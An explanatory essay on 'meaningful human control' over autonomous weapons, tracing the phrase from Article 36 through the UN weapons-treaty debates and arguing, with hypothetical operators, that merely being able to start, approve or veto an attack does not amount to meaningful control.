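# Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapons, and How It Differs from Causal Control

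## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and what it means to control something

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Critics of autonomous weapons demand that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase comes from this political debate, and its meaning is still disputed. A News reported that in November 2026 the treaty's member states gave their expert group two more years to work on an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

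### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition concerns what a weapon does after someone switches it on, and it requires no particular level of intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or a radar echo. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, such as the outline and infrared signature of a kind of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. Artificial intelligence may do the comparing, but so can a much simpler device. The definition therefore includes some old and crude weapons, such as landmines, whose only sensor reading is the pressure of a foot or a wheel.

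Warships use guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, against incoming missiles. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Phalanx searches for, tracks and fires on threats with no input from an operator during the engagement. It is harder to establish how many newer weapons work this way. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, which all campaign for a treaty, point to a growing number of reports that autonomous weapons are already being tested and used. A News cautions that public information does not always show how far people took part in a given attack.

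A remotely piloted drone can look identical to an autonomous weapon from the ground, but its pilot, who may be a continent away, watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon. The drone may fly itself between waypoints or keep its sights locked on a vehicle that the pilot has chosen. Neither ability makes it an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, which covers only weapons that themselves select targets and apply force to them.

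Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. The American Project Maven applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures and marks objects for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly compares telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Sari points out that both leave at least one human decision between the software's output and any use of force. He adds that such tools may sometimes reduce the operator's role to confirming what the software proposes. The definition therefore excludes this software whether an officer approves every suggestion after a glance or studies each one for a day.

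The hardest distinction to draw is between weapons that pursue a target someone has chosen and weapons that choose a target from a category. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by its operator is the first kind, while a missile sent to find any tank in a valley is the second, and is autonomous. The chair of the CCW's expert group made a similar distinction when he explained the group's working description shortly before its adoption in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he distinguished between a particular formation identified by the people planning an attack and a class of targets within which the system determines what to strike. He also said that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers meant it for.

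### The steps of an attack

In NATO's doctrine for planned attacks, which Sari sets out in detail, firing is the last step of a long process. Political leaders decide which kinds of target planners may consider, and the commander sets the objectives. Staff then look for candidates, describe each one and assess its importance to the enemy. Other staff check the intelligence behind it. Each candidate then undergoes a formal review of whether it is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. Planners rank the targets that pass and match weapons to them. Finally, the unit that fires must positively identify the object in front of it as the one on the list. Targets that turn up unexpectedly go through a faster, less formal version of the same process.

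Six steps are enough to examine control. The table compares who acts at each step when an armed force uses a remotely piloted drone and when it uses an autonomous weapon.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | A person | A person |
| Choosing the weapon | A person | A person, who also settles the target profile, the area and the duration |
| Activating it | A person, but no strike can follow without a further human act | A person; this is the last human act the strike requires |
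| Identifying a target | A person watching the sensor feed, perhaps with help from software | The weapon, by matching sensor readings to the profile |
| Selecting it for attack | A person | The weapon, within the category a person has set |
| Striking | A person releases the munition | The weapon; a supervisor, if there is one, may be able to stop it |

The fifth row needs a qualification. When people say that an autonomous weapon "selects its own targets", they combine two acts. A person has already chosen the category, such as armoured vehicles, and the machine finds a member of it. Sari concludes that selection is therefore never wholly automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. The ICRC likewise objects to saying that weapons make decisions, since a human always decides to launch the attack. Both points are fair, and they guard against imagining a machine that goes to war on its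 own initiative. But the person still hands over to the machine the choice of which particular vehicle to attack, and where and when to attack it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers and campaigners often sort weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding, selecting and striking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself, but a person watches and can veto the attack. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after activation.

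Under the definition used here, only the second and third arrangements involve an autonomous weapon, because an autonomous weapon attacks without further intervention, and a required approval is an intervention. With a veto, the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so an operator who hesitates or looks away has in effect let it happen. This is the usual arrangement today. The ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, that many of the weapons are fixed in place, and that armed forces mostly use them where there are no civilians. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also reports that these practices are loosening as armed forces take an interest in swarms, a wider range of targets, and offensive weapons that search an area for targets.

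A person's place in the loop can change while the weapon stays the same. If the enemy jams the radio link, a supervisor who was on the loop is now out of it. Something similar happens when a weapon works so fast that the supervisor formally has a veto but no time to use it. The three labels describe when a person may act, but not what that person knows at the time.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

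The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, and three of its principles apply to every attack.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Attackers also may not attack fighters who are surrendering or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness.

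Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

Precautions are the practical duties that go with distinction and proportionality. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. If they find out that they are aiming at something other than a military objective, or that the harm would be excessive, they must call off the attack.

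All of this requires judgement about particular circumstances, which can change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but is carrying only civilians again before the strike arrives. The bus could be a lawful target while it carried soldiers but not afterwards, though it looks the same throughout. Tanks, warships and military radars are easier to judge because they are military objectives "by nature" and seldom stop being so. People are the hardest to judge. A soldier's legal status can change within seconds, and the ICRC observes that a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may produce sensor readings much like those of a soldier about to shoulder one.

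The ICRC holds that the user of an autonomous weapon must judge whether an attack is lawful when activating the weapon, because that is when the attack begins and when a human being is certain to be present. The user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. That is feasible only under tight limits on targets, area and time, which is one reason the ICRC wants a treaty to impose them. Sari argues instead that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can discharge it in full at launch, and it remains open until someone or something has identified that person or object. This also makes proportionality harder to assess, since weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires a verified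 target.

Both readings have a drawback. Under the ICRC's, humans still make the legal judgement, but about a whole range of possible strikes. Under Sari's, the judgement is about the actual target, so some of the verification happens when the machine may be the only thing observing that target.

### A commander and her loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small winged aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds something to hit, and then dives into it. Suppose a commander launches one to halt an enemy advance. For two hours, it will search a stretch of countryside for armoured vehicles and strike whatever matches its target profile. She can abort the mission by radio at any time before the final dive, but the munition does not need her approval to strike, so she is on the loop.

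At launch, she knows why she is attacking, where the munition will search, and that it will be dangerous for only two hours. She also knows what sort of object its profile describes and how the munition performed in tests. She has the latest reconnaissance, which shows enemy armour on the road and no civilians nearby.

She does not know which vehicle the munition will hit, if any, or exactly when or where it will strike. The ICRC made this ignorance central to its 2021 account of autonomous weapons. As a result, she also cannot know whether a column of refugees will have reached the road by the second hour, whether an armoured carrier is serving as an ambulance or its crew has climbed out to surrender, or whether a large farm machine with a hot engine fits the target profile.

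An artillery officer does not know everything about where a shell will land either, and people can walk into the open while it is in the air. But the officer has chosen the place and time, and the shell lands soon after. The ICRC says that the difficulties of autonomous weapons do not arise with other weapons, or not to the same degree. With an autonomous weapon, the commander's last required act may come close to two hours before the strike, and the area may cover many square kilometres.

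The example is in some respects an easy case, because armoured vehicles are military objectives by nature, the search is limited in time and space, and the commander can abort. The same questions would be more serious for a munition that hunted for pickup trucks or people and that nobody could recall.

### Why control matters to responsibility

Suppose the munition destroys the ambulance. Anyone trying to establish who is responsible for the deaths would naturally begin by asking who was in control.

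We normally hold people answerable for what was in their control and excuse them, at least in part, for what was not. A driver who runs a red light while reading a message and hits a cyclist is to blame. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning may hit a cyclist just as hard and deserve no blame. Both drivers caused an injury by driving, but the second had no control over the brake failure.

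Courts draw similar distinctions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that some kinds of liability, such as the duty to pay for damage regardless of fault, require little more than a causal link between a person and an event. Criminal guilt usually also requires knowledge, intention, and the capacity and opportunity to act otherwise. They warn that a government can name an officer as responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon does, but if she lacked the relevant kind of control, the blame may be unfair and a court may decline to enforce it.

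The commander caused the strike by launching the munition, and she could have aborted it before the final dive. Does that mean she was in control of the strike, or does control require something more than the power to start and stop an attack?

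## How the call for meaningful human control arose

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered politics through *Killer Robots*, a short paper on British policy that Article 36 published in April 2013. Article 36 is a British organisation that works to prevent unnecessary harm from weapons. It shares its name with the provision of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In March 2012 the organisation had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. A year later it wanted to base that ban on a broader rule about what people must control when they use force.

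Others had already spoken of "human control" over weapons. A group of experts in Berlin warned in 2010 that people might lose this control, and the US Department of Defense used the phrase in a 2012 directive. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), mentions both the warning and the directive, and credits Article 36 with the phrase "meaningful human control".

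### What the British government had promised

On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". He admitted in the same answer that the results of a fully autonomous system's decisions might not be predictable in detail.

Article 36 compared this promise with Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, the Ministry of Defence's 2011 explanation of its approach to unmanned systems. The note gave the example of a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval, would then be "only a small technical step". The note considered this "entirely legal", provided someone could show that the controlling system had properly assessed the principles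 of the law of war and kept to the rules of engagement.

They expected testing the software to be slow and extremely expensive. They also thought distinction and proportionality would probably require a form of artificial intelligence, which they expected in less than 15 years. But they thought some autonomous operation was probably already achievable where targets were easy to tell apart and little else was around.

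The note can be reconciled with the minister's promise, because a government can rule out as policy what it believes the law permits. Article 36's stronger criticism was that the promise excluded very little, since nobody envisages a weapon that operates without a person having set its mission parameters. If setting parameters counts as control, the drone that fires in response to its own sensors is under human control, because somebody chose its search area and the kind of target it looks for. Article 36 held that this was clearly not enough, and used the word "meaningful" to distinguish sufficient control from merely setting parameters.

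Article 36 also objected that the ministry had described the law as a problem that a good enough machine might solve. No formula fixes how much civilian harm is excessive. Lawyers and governments differ in how they weigh that harm against military advantage, and the law leaves the decision to individual people, who are free to break the rule and choose to follow it. Article 36 argued that having a machine make this judgement would change the nature of the law, regardless of the outcome of any particular attack.

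Three years later the group was still pressing the British government to say more. UNA-UK, an association that supports the United Nations, also joined several organisations in asking the Foreign Secretary, Philip Hammond, to publicly back the principle of meaningful human control.

### A duty that attaches to each attack

Article 36 wanted a positive legal duty to maintain meaningful human control whenever a state uses force. A ban on weapons that did not allow such control would follow, since nobody could lawfully use them.

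At a minimum, the operator and the planners would need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects, and why any specific object had been identified as a target. A person would have to start the attack by a positive act, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome. The commander with the loitering munition performs the positive act when she launches it, but it is doubtful whether she has all the information Article 36 asked for, since she cannot know which vehicle it will pick.

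British ministers saw no need for a new treaty. Alistair Burt, at the Foreign Office, had told Parliament that existing law was sufficient to regulate such weapons. Article 36 replied that the government should support an explicit rule even if it believed that the law already excluded fully autonomous weapons, because a treaty would make this clear. If the government instead believed that the law allowed them, Article 36 argued, its promise of human control needed a legal basis that did not yet exist.

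The group attached the duty to individual attacks because the legal judgements required by the law of war also apply to individual attacks. It accepted that one attack may include several targets, but argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out successive attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, the surroundings and the effects. Article 36 gave the legal reason in a later paper, from April 2016. If commanders judged only a large operation as a whole, they might find it permissible because of its broad expected results, even though it contained many individual violations.

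### From a British dispute to a United Nations debate

Governments quickly took up the subject. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on lethal autonomous robots to the Human Rights Council, and 20 states responded. On 15 November the CCW's member states agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts in May 2014. A single objection could have blocked the meeting, because the CCW decides by consensus (Wareham, 2014, *Report on Activities*).

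Article 36 had prepared a memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, for the delegates who took that decision. The group wrote that no state was likely to defend a weapon that roamed at will and killed people without reporting back. It added that a person in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control, since that person might press a fire button every time a light comes on and have no other information. It asked delegates to work out what would count as meaningful human control over an individual attack.

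To keep the discussion away from science fiction, Article 36 used an existing weapon as the example in its memorandum. A sensor-fused munition searches a small area for a pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first object that matches. The commander positions the search area shortly before launch and makes no further decision about what the munition hits. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. Article 36 argued that if the area is small and fixed and the search is short, the commander should be able to know what else is there and judge the attack accordingly. It feared that as sensors improved, states would accept larger areas and longer searches until commanders could exercise little of this judgement.

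Delegations from 87 countries met in Geneva in May 2014. Wareham, who was coordinating the campaign for a ban, counted only five that asked for one (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan). She reported that most of those that spoke stressed meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions. The United States preferred to speak of "appropriate" levels of human judgment. The meeting's French chair, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, described support for the notion more cautiously than Wareham did. He wrote in his draft report, quoted in Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, that many speakers thought it "could be useful to address the question of autonomy" and that others wanted to study it further.

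UNIDIR's researchers asked later that year whether the phrase could organise the whole debate. They thought its plainness was an advantage, because governments without technical expertise could use it and it moved the discussion from guesses about future machines to what people expect of those who use weapons. They compared it with two alternatives. Delegates could ask only whether a weapon would predictably comply with existing law, but this assumes the law already contains every relevant ethical concern. Or they could require that a human intended each death, but they would then have to settle whether a designer's or programmer's intention was enough. The researchers thought meaningful human control included both concerns. They regarded it as a way to approach the problem and left hard cases open, such as jammed radio links and machines too fast to supervise.

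The phrase reached a much larger public in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The letter asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The institute's Max Tegmark reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed at the launch, along with more than 11,000 other people. The total later passed 34,000.

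The letter shows how widely people had accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" by 2015, but the signatories did not explain what they meant by it, and their main argument hardly depends on it. They feared an arms race that would make autonomous weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles and put them in the hands of terrorists, dictators and warlords. But a warlord who sends armed quadcopters to kill members of an ethnic group may understand and control them very well, so human control over a weapon does not protect people from whoever controls it.

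### The two premises of 2016

Roff and Moyes (2016) stated the idea most clearly in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the CCW's third expert meeting. Heather Roff researched international relations at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes was the managing partner of Article 36. They derived the requirement from two premises. One is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that someone who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have human control in a substantive sense.

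The person at the button has a great deal of causal control. The weapon fires only if she presses the button, she presses it on purpose, and she could choose not to. Because she is in the loop, the weapon is not even autonomous. Roff and Moyes nevertheless deny that she has control in the sense that matters, so they must mean something more than the power to cause or prevent an attack. In their example, she lacks any understanding of what she is doing, so she will fire at a school bus if the computer prompts her to.

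In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof agrees about this case, though she is sceptical of much else that people have written about the phrase. She calls such an operator a rubber stamp and thinks the operator would probably end up as a legal and moral scapegoat.

Neither premise comes with much of an argument. The one about machines rests on what most people think, and the one about the button relies on the reader's reaction to an extreme case. They establish that some control is necessary and that merely giving approval is not enough. They don't settle intermediate cases such as that of the commander with the loitering munition, who knows far more than the person at the button but less than a drone pilot who watches the target on a screen. The button example also doesn't show what else the operator would need. It might be a picture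 of the target, an understanding of how the computer works, more time, or a willingness to consider whether the people in front of the weapon ought to die.

### Three worries behind one phrase

By 2016 campaigners were presenting human control as an answer to several problems at once. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that a legal requirement of control would resolve many of the moral and legal concerns about fully autonomous weapons. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini later used the three most prominent objections to work out what the requirement should contain. As Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) set them out, critics hold that:

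- machines will break the law of war, because they cannot comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions;
- machines should not decide on death, because this violates human dignity;
- no one will be responsible when an autonomous weapon does something terrible.

The worry about the law depends partly on how capable the machines become. At the 2014 meeting the roboticist Ronald Arkin described human beings as "the weakest point in the kill chain" and said that properly developed robots could behave more ethically than soldiers. He opposed deploying them before they could comply with the law. But if he is right about their potential, concern for civilians may one day be a reason to use them. Technical progress does less to resolve Article 36's version of the worry. Article 36 holds that the law of war addresses human beings and requires them to make certain judgements, so even a machine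 that always hit lawful targets could not make those judgements for them.

The objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity does not depend on how accurate they are either. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the same meeting that a machine could not understand the value of a human life, and Heyns also regarded dignity as essential to the question. The objection is strongest against weapons that target people and has little force against those that shoot down incoming missiles. Its proponents also have to explain why it applies to autonomous weapons in particular, since an artillery crew firing at a map reference never considers the individuals who will die there.

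Addressing the worry about responsibility requires a person whom others can fairly hold to account. That person would presumably have to understand the weapon beforehand, but it is less clear that they must approve each strike. The three worries can therefore justify different amounts of control at different times. Two governments that both insist on meaningful human control may disagree about a particular weapon because they are worried about different things.

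### Control over what?

Article 36 wrote of control "over individual attacks", but many people who adopted the phrase left out those last three words. UNIDIR's researchers noticed this in 2014 and listed three things that a speaker might want humans to control: the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack.

Someone who wants control over the weapon itself will focus on its design, which can be inspected before an army buys it. But design alone cannot settle whether a weapon is under meaningful control, because the same weapon may be easy to control in one place and hard to control in another. Article 36 (2014) discusses the British Brimstone missile, which can find its own targets by radar. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to monitor each attack until impact, which led to additional mechanisms for human oversight of the final target selection. A commander might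 have judged the original version acceptable for a tank battle on an empty plain.

The critical functions are the steps that matter most in an attack. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), a report on an expert meeting held that March, lists them as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Requiring a person to carry out or approve each of these steps would ban all autonomous weapons, even ship-mounted guns such as the Phalanx. Norway came close to this position in 2014 when it described the weapons at issue as ones that attack "without any meaningful human control". Under that description, autonomous weapons lack such control by definition, so the dispute becomes which weapons count as autonomous.

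If human control is required only over each attack, a weapon may find its own target, provided that a person has judged the attack that the strike is part of. How strict this requirement is depends almost entirely on how large an attack can be. Roff and Moyes insist that the judgement belongs at the tactical level, with the people who plan or order a particular attack, and that a general's orders for a whole campaign cannot replace it. They concede that the law does not define in practical terms how far apart the targets may be or how long the attack may last. A commander might send a group of munitions to search a province for a week, call this one attack, and say that she had judged it at the start.

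Roff and Moyes wanted a requirement of meaningful control to prevent this stretching of the word. The proposal is somewhat circular, since it uses attacks to define what people must control and then uses control to limit how large an attack may be. Article 36 acknowledged in its 2016 paper that neither existing law nor its account of control immediately resolves the question. It hoped that states would settle the limits through discussion once they had accepted the principle.

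### Is the phrase empty?

Some governments doubted that they should accept the concept. Crootof quotes the chair's report on the 2015 expert meeting, according to which several states found it "too vague, subjective and unclear". She illustrates the difficulty with three imaginary states that could all sign the same declaration. One thinks that meaningful control requires informed human approval of every action the weapon might take, another is satisfied with a supervisor who can veto, and the third thinks the original programming is enough. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* repeated the complaint after a conference in Vienna in 2024.

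Article 36 replied that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of the word "meaningful", which was to show delegates that they still had to define the control they wanted. "Appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until they did. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" because the word is general and suggests something human rather than bureaucratic.

Crootof gives a more positive defence of this openness. States often agree on a broad principle, such as the right to life, and argue later about how it applies to abortion and capital punishment. The law of war already forbids weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", although governments have disagreed about whether this covers landmines that switch themselves off. UNIDIR's researchers made a similar comparison with the ban on unnecessary suffering. The phrase also prompted discussion among governments. *Filling the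 Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) contrasts the immediate interest that a number of states took in it with their response to calls for a ban.

The defence explains the diplomacy well, but a phrase that everyone can accept may hide disagreements about every actual weapon. The phrase is fairly clear about extreme cases and vague about those in between. Anyone who uses it as Article 36 did must reject the views that programming alone is enough and that approval by someone who understands nothing about what they are approving is enough. Whether a supervisor with a veto has meaningful control remains open.

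Crootof's more serious complaint is that a demanding definition could weaken the protections civilians already have. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of these weapons, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Crootof replies that this would make many existing weapons unlawful. People have attacked without a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and even a thrown rock can't be called back. She also considers a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a pilot on board. The munition will often be safer for both sides, so a rule that favoured the bomber because it gives more control could lead to more deaths. She therefore wants distinction, proportionality and precautions to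 be minimum requirements, and would reject any definition that puts control first when doing so increases the danger to soldiers and civilians.

Article 36 also worried about diluting the law, but expected this to happen through ever larger attacks that nobody had properly judged. The two fears are compatible, and a moderate requirement might address both. Crootof's floor is harder to reconcile with the worry about dignity. She values control only when it helps to protect people, while someone who believes that a machine should never decide on a person's death will want to keep human control even where the machine would kill fewer people by mistake.

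## Causal control and why it is judged insufficient

An operator who fires whenever a computer prompts her has causal control over the weapon. Those who want a richer notion of control argue that a person can have causal control over an attack and still lack something important.

### Making a difference

A person has causal control over an outcome if choosing differently would have caused a different outcome. A correlation between choice and outcome is not enough. If a forecaster had predicted sunshine, the day would probably have been sunny, but the forecast would not have caused the sunshine.

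In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) uses a stricter version to explain when people control their own actions. He requires that the person would not have acted without the intention, and that she would have acted in the same way with the same intention in similar circumstances. A committee member who raises her arm to vote meets both requirements. A reflex, such as a knee jerk, meets neither because no intention explains it.

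The commander with the loitering munition meets the first of List's two requirements but not the second. She made a difference to the destruction of the vehicle that the munition hit, because it would have survived if she had not launched. But if she had launched a minute later, the munition might have hit another vehicle or none. Her launch reliably creates a two-hour danger to anything in the area that fits the target profile, but it does not reliably destroy any particular vehicle. By the simpler definition, which includes only the first requirement, she has causal control over the strike.

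People can have causal control over an attack in several ways. They can start it, approve it when a machine proposes it, veto it once it is under way, or steer it by changing where, when or what the weapon strikes. A person with the power to approve or veto an attack decides yes or no whether it happens. A person who starts an attack has one opportunity to prevent everything that follows, which is before starting it. If two officers must each turn a key to launch, each can prevent the launch but cannot cause it alone.

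Steering usually offers more than two options, and a swordsman can steer his blow until it lands. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) treat killing an enemy with a sword, an axe or bare hands as the ideal form of meaningful human control.

Engineers usually use "control" in a different sense, to mean holding a variable at a set value. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heating on or off to correct the difference, all without choosing anything. Someone who throws a stone through a window has causal control over the breakage, but once the stone has left her hand she has no control in the engineer's sense, because she cannot correct its path.

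A homing missile involves both kinds of control. Its computer keeps it on course by correcting small errors, while the pilot determines whether it is launched. One observer can therefore say that the computer controls the missile and another that the pilot does, and both can be right. Better control in the engineer's sense makes the missile more accurate, but an accurate missile may still be heading for a target that nobody should attack.

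### Four operators

If causal control were enough for meaningful control, anyone who could start, approve, veto or steer an attack would have meaningful control over it. This can be tested by considering four hypothetical operators.

In Horowitz and Scharre's version of the button case, a person must press a button to fire a weapon every time a light bulb comes on. They call these presses reflexive, although the operator is following an instruction and could refuse, unlike in a true reflex such as the knee jerk. Their objection is that she does not make an informed decision.

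Horowitz and Scharre also discuss a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. Like the button operator, the pilot acts on a machine's signal. He may have only seconds to decide, and everything he knows about the target's position comes from sensors and computers. They still hold that he has meaningful control, because he combines the sensor data with what he knows about the weapon and the situation to judge whether this attack is lawful and appropriate. The pilot and the button operator have much the same power over their weapons, so that power cannot explain why only the pilot has meaningful control.

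An operator may also be able to influence only a part of the process that matters little morally, a possibility raised by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. In a hypothetical case, a technician can change the route, speed and height of a group of loitering munitions, and so affect when and where someone is killed, while software determines what they attack using a target profile she has never seen.

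Whether this is a problem depends on who controls the rest. Armed forces normally divide the work. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a pilot may bomb a fixed target that lawyers, staff and commanders have already approved, and those people are then responsible for choosing it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, a 2026 paper on applying the idea of human control to cyberattacks, credits the researcher Ekelhof with showing that control is spread across the targeting process rather than located at a trigger. The technician's position is worrying only if nobody else controls the choice of targets. In that case, her presence may give the false impression that somebody does.

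Another operator lacks the psychological capacity to respond in the time she has. She supervises an automatic air-defence gun and has four seconds to veto its attack on an approaching aircraft. Her screen shows the aircraft's height, speed and radio signals, but she would need twenty seconds to work out from these that it is an airliner, so in four seconds she can only guess. She still has causal control, because the gun would have stopped if she had chosen to stop it. The definition does not require that she could have based that choice on anything relevant. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI, similarly notes that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight more formal than meaningful.

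Lack of time does not always have this effect. Horowitz and Scharre treat soldiers entering a room as exercising human control, even though the soldiers may have only a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. A trained soldier can often recognise a raised rifle that quickly. The test is whether a person can respond to the relevant facts in the time available, which varies with the task and the training.

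The last operator misjudges what her weapon can do. Suppose the commander with the loitering munition believes it can recognise the red cross on an ambulance, because the manual wrongly says so. She has two hours, good reconnaissance and a working abort switch, but when an ambulance drives into the search area, she sees no reason to use the switch. She is right about how much power she has over the weapon but wrong about what it will do if she leaves it alone. How far the mistake excuses her depends on how she came to make it. She may well be to blame if she skipped the training that would have corrected it, but much less so if everyone she could have asked believed the manual too.

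### The argument, premise by premise

The argument against causal control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaningful human control is the control that makes a person fairly answerable for what a weapon does and that guards against unreasonable risk.
2. These operators have causal control over an attack.
3. Either they are not fairly answerable for the result, or the guard against unreasonable risk fails.
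4. So causal control is not sufficient for meaningful human control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a single convincing operator would be enough to establish it.

The opening premise is that meaningful control is defined by its purpose. Veluwenkamp (2022) writes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the term is supposed to specify when an artificial system is under the right kind of control to avoid responsibility gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) puts more weight on risk, and describes the task as building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable rather than finding someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want control both to avoid responsibility gaps and to keep risk morally acceptable.

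One of these purposes can be met without the other. A commander who knowingly fires an indiscriminate rocket into a town is fully answerable for a risk she should never have imposed. A very reliable machine might keep risks low even if nobody understood it well enough to answer for it. If meaningful control must serve both purposes, as the premise requires, then a person who fails at either one lacks it.

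*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) instead describes meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. An inspector could check for this more easily than for whether someone can fairly answer for the outcome. But the supervisor with four seconds would probably have meaningful control under this definition, since she watches the gun and can stop it. Governments seem to have little reason to insist on such control if it neither protects the airliner nor leaves anyone who can fairly answer for its destruction.

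The second premise is weakest for the technician, who controls the munitions' route but not whom they attack. Each of the other three could have deliberately prevented an attack.

The third premise may not hold for the button operator, because if she knows that the button fires a weapon, we can blame her for agreeing to press it blindly. Her control still fails to guard against unreasonable risk, since she will fire at a school bus as readily as at a tank. The supervisor and the misinformed commander are better examples of people it would be unfair to blame, provided that neither is responsible for the problem.

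### Paying for harm and being guilty of it

A possible objection to the third premise is that the law often holds people responsible for harm they neither intended nor foresaw. Under strict liability, a company that stores explosives may have to pay for the damage if they blow up, however careful it was. Criminal guilt usually also requires knowledge and intention.

The case of the misinformed commander illustrates this difference. If her country's law made officers strictly liable for damage done by weapons they launch, she would have to pay for the ambulance, and her honest belief in the manual would be no defence. But to convict her of the war crime of attacking it, a prosecutor would ordinarily have to prove that she meant to hit an ambulance or knew that she would. Roff and Moyes mention the view that a commander might be guilty of recklessness at most, but they say that international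 law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities.

A commander's legal responsibility for her subordinates also depends on control. Roff and Moyes explain that she can be guilty of negligence for failing to prevent or punish their crimes, but only if she had "effective control" over them. They write that holding her responsible for people outside her control would be a form of strict liability. They would consider adapting strict liability, recklessness and dereliction of duty to autonomous weapons if the existing rules prove insufficient.

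Crootof has proposed holding states responsible for what she calls "war torts". *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* summarises her argument that harm from autonomous weapons calls for such a regime because no individual acts with the required intent. This may be a good way to compensate the families of those killed in the ambulance. But it gives no one control over the weapon, since a government can pay compensation for a strike that none of its officers foresaw.

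Strict liability therefore does not refute the third premise, which concerns whether a person deserves blame. Under strict liability, someone may have to pay without deserving any.

### Would more power be enough?

A defender of causal control can accept all of this and still see no need for a new concept, because these operators may simply have too little causal control. The button operator controls whether the weapon fires, but she cannot fire at tanks while sparing buses. In List's terms, her intentions do not make the difference between an attack on soldiers and an attack on schoolchildren, though with a camera they could. Giving the supervisor thirty seconds, the technician a say in the targets and the commander an accurate manual would seem to solve the problem in their cases too.

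The practical proposals fit this objection well, because an army could meet their requirements without settling any philosophical question about control. Horowitz and Scharre want operators to make informed, conscious decisions, to know enough to ensure that their actions are lawful, and to be properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control. Roff and Moyes ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information and timely human action.

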